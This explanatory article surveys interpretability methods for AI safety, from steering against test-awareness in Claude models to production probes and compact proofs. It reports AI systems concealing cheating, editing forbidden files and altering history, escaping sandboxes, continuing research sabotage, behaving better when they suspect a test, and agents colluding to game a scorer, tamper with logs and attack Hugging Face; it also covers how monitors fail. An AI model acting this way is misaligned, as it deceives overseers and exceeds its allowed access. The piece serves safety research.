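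A second comparison used only the models' outputs. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever differs between two models' scores:

$$\ell_{amplified} = \ell_{new} + \alpha\,(\ell_{new} - \ell_{old})$$

If the word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, it scores 3 when $\alpha = 1$. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made remarks about testing more frequent and often earlier in the answer. In one example, the amplified version mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not. Someone with both models' full scores could therefore have found signs of unspoken suspicion without examining any activations.

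Neither comparison shows whether the suspicion affects what the model does. To test this, the researchers steered against 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. One of those four was the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus those at the end of "The following is a real scenario." The researchers steered at every token and adjusted the strength by hand, aiming for a large effect without garbled answers.

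| Test | Answers that mention a test, before steering (%) | Misaligned actions before steering (%) | Highest rate of misaligned actions after steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100 | 0 | a few |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, suppression either raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1 and 5 per cent or had no effect on it. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This caused no misaligned actions, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the network.

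Without steering, the older Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. So even when steering suppressed its recognition of tests, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and in some cases did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model partly in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

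The transcripts had already shown that the model rarely misbehaved when it said it suspected a test. Steering added evidence about unstated suspicion. In one honeypot, the unaltered model refused to delete files containing evidence of misconduct and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for testing, it deleted the files. This suggests that unstated suspicion contributed to the refusal, but the steered model also skipped the written reasoning that usually precedes such an act, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning more generally. A direction might also mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, though Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the prompt pairs do not refer to good or bad conduct.

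The link between these features and behaviour was much weaker when nobody steered the model. Anthropic sampled 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, ten for each honeypot. Among the answers that did not mention a test, four of the features weakly predicted which ones were misaligned, though better than chance. These features explain little of why the model misbehaves on one attempt and not on the next.

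The researchers also suppressed some of the directions during longer simulated conversations, with another model playing the auditor. Suppressing two of them increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Mostly, the model became more willing to follow harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but added that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release reviews. It still judged the model very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. Outside researchers can't repeat the steering because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights.

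### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. By then, the company was using features to search training records as well as to study tests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card's methods, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find the features that most influenced the model's outputs. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

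*Section 4b*, a summary from the same site, describes the search, in which an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. It flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking (earning a reward without properly doing the task) reached the 99th percentile of their activation, then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for concerning behaviour. The percentile threshold gives reviewers a manageable set of transcripts when there are far too many to read. However, it always flags some, however well a model behaves, so the number of flags doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves.

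In the most striking episodes, early versions of the model covered up what they had done. This happened in less than 0.001 per cent of interactions, according to kenhuangus, a commentator on the card. In one case, the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. In another, it exploited a flaw to edit files it had no permission to change, and altered the change history to hide the edits. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes.

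The transcripts alone revealed much of this. akulakov, another commentator, quotes the model's written reasoning in the estimation case, where it chose an error range that was "tight but not implausibly tight". A reader hardly needs a feature to see that the model wanted its answer to look like an honest estimate. Hiding edits from a change history also leaves evidence in the record of the model's commands. However, akulakov describes the written reasoning during the cover-ups as clean, so the features may have added more there. They are evidence that the concealment was deliberate, but not proof, because a feature labelled "concealment" might be active whenever the model processes something related to hiding.

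Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, descriptions produced by natural-language autoencoders showed the model thinking about how to avoid detection. Such descriptions also helped researchers discover the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The second result is more useful for debugging because a developer can check a claim about training data by changing the data and training again, whereas nobody has an independent way to check what a model was thinking.

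Researchers have used similar tools to estimate how often Claude suspects a test without mentioning it. Failure-First's outside analysis of the Mythos Preview card puts the figure at 7.6 per cent of turns in audit conversations. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that natural-language autoencoders indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real user traffic. Claude's written answers did not show this pattern. The gap suggests that some benchmarks seem artificial to the model, but the tool may be responsible for part of it. If the tool's output is partly a guess based on the text, it would report suspicion more often on benchmark problems because they look different from ordinary conversations.

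Anthropic based its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview on evidence other than interpretability. According to *Overview*, which summarises the whole card, the reason was the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Ordinary performance tests can measure these, such as the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, on which the model passed every task.

### Scoring test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

Later cards make broader claims about what a model is aware of. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

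A transcript can show that an action was reckless. The right fix depends on whether the model recognised this, because a model that hasn't learned a rule needs different training from one that has learned it but breaks it. A reviewer could ask the model in a separate conversation whether the action is allowed. That would test whether the model has learned the rule, but not whether it recognised that the rule applied when it acted.

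Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

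Anthropic also scored evaluation awareness in transcripts of its automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it makes.

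| Model | Used something outside the sandbox (% of scenarios) | Awareness score of 6 or more (% of audit transcripts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21 | 35 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 | 43 |

Mythos 5.2 escaped least often and was the most likely to treat an audit as a test, so it may have held back because it suspected it was being tested. But Mythos 5.1 escaped more than six times as often as Opus 5.5, even though their awareness scores were almost the same. Something other than awareness must explain most of that difference, unless the two models differed in how readily they recognised the sandbox scenarios as tests, since those scenarios were separate from the audits.

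cheema, a user of the forum LessWrong, complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. A score of 6 implies that suspicion influenced a choice, but it doesn't show whether the model became more careful or by how much. It is also a causal claim based on readings, which is the use that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' CHIVE tests give most reason to doubt. Anthropic had better evidence for Sonnet 4.5, where it suppressed the suspicion and counted the misaligned actions that followed. The company acknowledges part of the problem. In its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

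Two days after the release, an outsider published an estimate of the effect that required adding only one sentence to a prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot in which the model often cheated. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, and Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. But it estimates the direction and size of the effect, at least in that environment, and anyone who can prompt the model can try to repeat it.

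Editing a prompt is an easy way to tell a model that it is in a test, but adding a sentence that says the scenario is real might make the model more suspicious. Steering against a direction that represents being tested avoids this problem, so there is still a good reason to run the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on newer models.

Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security lists interpretability research as one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. It is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, all tested the underlying model before release. But according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested the capabilities of an early version,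 so METR's results can't confirm the awareness scores.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents did this. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

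According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigators' findings, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole ExploitGym evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

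Investigators could answer many of the questions from the agents' messages and chain of thought alone. In remarks reposted by The Code, one investigator said that they had mapped out the overall story and gained a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, including whether the agents knew that what they were doing was undesired. Anthropic had used interpretability to answer much the same question about Mythos 5. In its reasoning, one OpenAI agent described the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. The same investigator warned that incidents like this are difficult to understand and will probably get harder.

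The written record is less helpful for finding the origin of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR would want investigators to try to trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs and establish whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the cause. METR would also want them to examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

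Internal tools might help with the first question, as they did when Anthropic traced the language bug in Opus 4.6 to its training data. OpenAI has relevant methods too, but it studied emergent misalignment in models that researchers had fine-tuned to produce it. For an incident like this one, investigators would probably need training snapshots and training data as well as the final model.

noze also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Reading activations afterwards would not necessarily solve this problem, because researchers usually obtain them by running a saved transcript through the model again. If the transcript is false, the activations will come from a model reading the false version. A developer would need to save the activations, or the results of any probes, while the agents are working and keep them where the agents can't alter them.

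## Checking a model's reasoning and outputs as it runs

Release reviews and incident investigations cover a sample of a model's behaviour. A developer may also want to check every request while the model is in use, and that check has to use little compute because it runs millions of times. The most obvious way is to have a second language model read each prompt or the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. An internal check uses the model's activations instead.

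### How a probe raises an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained them on prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, the simplest probe gives a prompt of $n$ tokens the score

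$$p = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j\right)$$

where $w$ is a learned list of weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that attacks score close to 1 and harmless prompts close to 0. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the developer can block the answer or take some other precaution. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with values of $w \cdot x_j$ of 4, 1 and 1, and $b$ is −1. The average is 2, so the score is $\sigma(1)$ = 0.73. That raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

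A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, which outnumber the true ones when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe detects 95 per cent of harmful requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is true. Detecting every harmful request would raise that proportion only to about one in 101, whereas flagging just 0.1 per cent of harmless requests would raise it to about one in 12.

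Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, because these questions are harder to tell from attacks and an occasional mistake on them is more acceptable.

### Plain probes and sparse-autoencoder probes

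A plain probe can use any pattern in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples only by accident. A probe that uses only a few sparse autoencoder features might avoid these accidental patterns, if those features match the concepts that matter. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

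On the new kinds of prompts, the plain probe rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature separated even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 features did, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they were noticeably worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single features and the plain probe. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on the new kinds of prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information.

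The features were more useful for checking the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this flaw before the final comparison, so the plain probe benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed. They doubt they would have noticed the flaw with plain probes alone, but accept that simpler methods could have found it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), simple alternatives did find similar flaws in datasets. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets in that study, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve the results.

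Smith's team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing these results along with failures on other tasks. Sam Marks, first author of the study that removed gender features from a profession classifier, objected that the experiment tests something narrower. Even a perfect autoencoder might not give better probes, he argued, because a classifier does not necessarily generalise better when it depends on fewer concepts. He thinks a fairer test is to have people choose which features a classifier may use, as his own study did. But he acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words works well on that study's task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

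Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most comparisons of autoencoders with probes use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, which could make autoencoders look less useful than they are in practice. This criticism applies less to Smith and colleagues, who deliberately tested on new kinds of prompt. Their result covers only one concept in one model, but it makes a plain probe the sensible first choice for a developer with good labels.

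Marks would not count a plain probe as interpretability if the engineer uses it only as a classifier. The alarm works even if nobody understands the direction $w$. The success of probes therefore shows that access to activations is valuable, but it is little evidence of the value of explaining them.

### Longer prompts and real traffic

Even a good plain probe can fail when real use differs from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on long prompts, including harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and on conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns.

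| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| Selected new probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

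The plain probe averages over all tokens, so a few relevant ones make almost no difference in a very long prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it had the same problem. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but a long prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of this type flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

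The researchers also combined all the error rates into one weighted figure, which was 6.2 per cent for the plain average probe, 2.6 for the selected probe and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures support the paper's more cautious claim that its probes are comparable to the language models, but not its occasional claim that they are better. The probe's cost is more than 10,000 times lower because Gemini has already computed the activations. On attacks that another model had rewritten to be harder to recognise, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

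A developer can combine the two in a cascade, accepting the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sending only the prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

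False alarms remain a problem at these rates. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and all prompts were short, only about one in 78 of the selected probe's alarms would be correct. It therefore makes more sense to respond to an alarm with a closer check than by punishing the user.

### Classifying each step of reasoning

A probe's score doesn't explain what went wrong in a computation. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to use more of the mechanism. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, predicts whether each step in a chain of thought is correct. The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It has four stages:

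1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder.
2. Build an attribution graph for each written step.
3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence, for example 80 per cent, and describe them with a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strong they are, how densely they are connected, and how confident the model is in its next token.
4. Train a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

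The classifier uses only statistics about the graph, not the meaning of any feature. The graphs also describe the model with transcoders in it, not the original model.

This table gives the chance that each method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. The black-box methods use the probabilities or logits that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The simpler white-box methods include plain probes and measures of how activations change from layer to layer. For both groups, the table shows the best method for each task.

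| Task | Best black-box method | Best simpler white-box method | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The graph classifier performed best on every task. Plain probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56, far below their results on harmful requests, so the graph seems to contain information about errors that a probe on averaged activations misses. When the researchers left out one group of numbers at a time, performance on arithmetic fell most without the statistics on individual features and least without those on the graph's shape. The advantage may therefore come mostly from which features are active and how strongly, and less from the circuit's structure.

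The false alarm rates are too high for routine use. If set to catch 95 per cent of arithmetic errors, the classifier would also flag 37 per cent of correct steps, compared with 63 per cent for the best alternative. To catch the same share of errors on the logic task, it would flag 79 per cent of correct steps. Only 0.2 per cent of steps in that task were wrong, so about one in 417 flagged steps would contain an error. The graph statistics for incorrect steps fell within the range of those for correct steps, which suggests that many errors come from computations that closely resemble successful ones.

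The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best black-box method. One trained on word problems scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks gave scores of 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on word problems, about the same as the specialised classifiers, but only 0.65 on logic. A developer would therefore need labelled errors from every kind of reasoning the model does.

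These comparisons omit the most natural alternative, a program or language model that checks the written step. A simple program produced the correct labels for logic and arithmetic, while a stronger language model produced those for word problems, and people reviewed a substantial share of them. So all three tasks already had a better verifier that needed only the text. Zhao and colleagues say that their method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier and present it as a tool for studying why reasoning fails.

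The classifier helped the researchers repair two errors. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important inputs led the researchers to an unusually active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero just before the error, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. An ordinary calculator would also have fixed this error. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two chosen examples show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they work.

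### Reading the chain of thought

A text checker can show that a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong, but even a correct step may not be one the model used. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, its written calculation looked like real work. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for differences between the internal computation and the written reasoning. It builds graphs for selected tokens in the reasoning and combines them into a compact graph for each sentence.

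Reading the chain of thought is still the easiest way to monitor a model that writes one. It requires no labels or access to activations, and it can reveal plans that nobody thought to train a probe for. Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack this way. But the text is useful only if it includes the considerations that affect the model's actions.

*excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's notes on the April 2026 report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that gave models a task in which small acts of research sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases and an earlier snapshot in 12 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs were much more likely than those of the other models to conflict with its reasoning. A monitor that checked only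 the output could have missed the sabotage, so reading the reasoning as well would probably have helped in this test.

The rise in evaluation-awareness scores with Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. As cheema points out, evaluation awareness may appear in the reasoning text or only in the model's internals, and the card does not make clear how common it is. A higher score could mean that the reasoning text now leaves more out, or that evaluation awareness has become more common and appears in the text. To find out whether chains of thought are becoming less informative, a developer could plant the same faults in successive models and count how many a reader of the reasoning text finds in each.

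Training a model against a monitor can also make that monitor less reliable, whether it uses text or activations.

### Content that a model could put into words

A chain of thought can leave out something the model could have written, or something it could not have put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to separate these cases. The study, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for activations that would make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, the method computes

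$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{final,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The fraction is a table of how much each number in the final layer at token $t'$ changes when a number in layer $\ell$ at token $t$ changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 prompts, all tokens $t$, and every token $t'$ from $t$ onward. Averaging keeps the model's general tendency to produce a word and removes most of what is specific to one prompt. The second formula multiplies the activation by the average table $J_\ell$, rescales the result, and uses the model's output weights $W_U$ to turn it into a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Replacing $J_\ell$ with a table that leaves the activation unchanged gives the older logit lens, which works less well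 in earlier layers.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

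The content the lens picks out accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on reasoning. In one test, the researchers built a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. When they also held the lens content at its original values, swapping the remainder succeeded in only 6 per cent of trials, so most of its effect had come through the lens content.

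This could give a monitor information that the model's text omits. In safety tests, the lens showed words related to manipulation and panic that were not explicit in the outputs. Sometimes it also showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise displayed, much as steering did in the Sonnet 4.5 review. The lens needs no labels or second network, but a developer using it as an alarm would still have to choose a threshold and measure its false alarms.

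Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Swaps were less reliable in a broader test that used the same replacement in several questions. Only 76 of 192 trials gave the expected answer, and results were particularly poor for number words.

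Some processing does not seem to depend on the content that the lens shows. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. In another test, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the way people can describe a deliberate plan but not the brain activity that controls their posture, though it takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. This makes monitoring harder, because a fault in such automatic processing might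 not appear in either the chain of thought or the lens, even if the model honestly reports what it can.

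## Proving performance from a reverse-engineered algorithm

A proof covers a whole set of inputs, unlike a monitor, which checks one request at a time. The most direct way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input, but this takes too long unless the set is very small. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowing a network's algorithm makes a shorter proof possible. Their proofs concern performance over all inputs, whereas general-purpose network verifiers mostly deal with small changes to a given input.

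### The task and the theorem

The researchers trained small transformers to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each number is a token from 0 to 63. For the sequence 12, 30, 45, 20, the right output is 45. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and vectors of 32 numbers. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

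For a model $M$, the theorem has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t_{max},\, M(t))\right] \ge b$$

Here $t$ is a random sequence, with all sequences equally likely, and $t_{max}$ is its largest number. The function $f$ is 1 if the model outputs that number and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the model's accuracy, and $b$ is the accuracy the proof guarantees.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, given the weights of any model of this design, never outputs a number above that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one particular model, which gives the lower bound $b$. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing $b$ by the true accuracy. Proving that the accuracy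 is at least zero requires no computation, but that bound is "vacuous" because it rules nothing out.

Running the model on every sequence gives a perfectly tight bound. With K = 4 there are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 sequences, and the check takes about 140 trillion operations. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the count by 64, and K = 4 was the largest case the researchers could feasibly check this way.

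### Replacing parts of the exhaustive check

The model's attention head gives each number in the sequence a score that depends almost entirely on the number's size, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.5. If the two largest numbers are 45 and 44, the head puts about 77 per cent of its weight on 45 and nearly all the rest on 44. It then copies what it attends to, so 45 becomes the most likely output.

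Two other influences hardly matter: the order of the numbers, and a direct path by which the last number in the sequence affects the output without passing through the head. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

These facts let a proof skip much of the exhaustive check. Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To show that the model is right on 12, 30, 45, 20, the proof only has to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 12, 12, 45, 20 and 30, 30, 45, 20. Because order hardly matters, the proof can assume the worst order for each combination instead of testing every order.

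Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work now scales with $64^3$ = 262,144, regardless of sequence length. It needs about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than the exhaustive check, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. The missing 4.6 percentage points come mostly from sequences that the model gets right but the proof has to count as possible errors.

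Even shorter proofs check only the $64^2$ = 4,096 pairs of numbers. The attention scores barely depend on the last number, so the proof can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most harmful of them is present. The direct path has little effect, so the proof can use its worst value throughout. However, the proof then often combines worst cases that could never occur together.

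The researchers recover part of the loss with a rearrangement they call the "mean+diff trick". Suppose two parts of a model contribute to the right answer's lead over its rivals, and both contributions depend on the same number $y$.

| | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ = 1 | 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
| $y$ = 2 | 10 | −1 to 1 | 9 to 11 |

The lead is never below 9, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −1, for a total of −1, so it can't rule out a wrong answer. Moving the second part's average for each $y$ into the first part gives a tighter bound. The first part is then 10 in both rows, what remains of the second is never below −1, and the bound is 9.

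Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model: the exhaustive check, the cubic proof, and 100 variants that avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The table shows the average for each main type of strategy across the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92 |
| Combinations of three numbers (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3 |
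| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Pairs, without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9 |
| Pairs, with attention simplified to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5 |
| Pairs, with attention and direct path both simplified | 2 million | 61.0 |
| Pairs, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6 |

Using the algorithm's structure made the check far shorter but weakened the guarantee. The later simplifications barely shortened it further at this size, partly because the researchers found no short way to check the copying step.

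The cubic proof is most useful for longer sequences. The researchers trained 604 more models with different values of K. For K = 20, the exhaustive check would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimated at about $2^{70}$ times the computing used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent, compared with a true accuracy of about 99.5 per cent.

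That estimate of the true accuracy came from sampling, which needs no knowledge of the algorithm. For K = 4, testing 100,000 random sequences would usually give the accuracy to within 0.02 percentage points. The proof makes it certain that the accuracy is not below the bound. But the bound applies only to average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3 per cent does not rule out a planted trigger that affects one sequence in a million.

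### Structureless noise

The researchers found that a proof gives a tighter bound when its explanation is more faithful to the model. For example, several proofs replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, which is that larger numbers get more attention. The guarantees tended to be higher for models in which this pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long.

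But even a small unexplained part of the network can ruin a proof. The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices, and simplifying their product introduced little error. Simplifying each matrix before the multiplication was quicker, but it introduced a small error in each one, and the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

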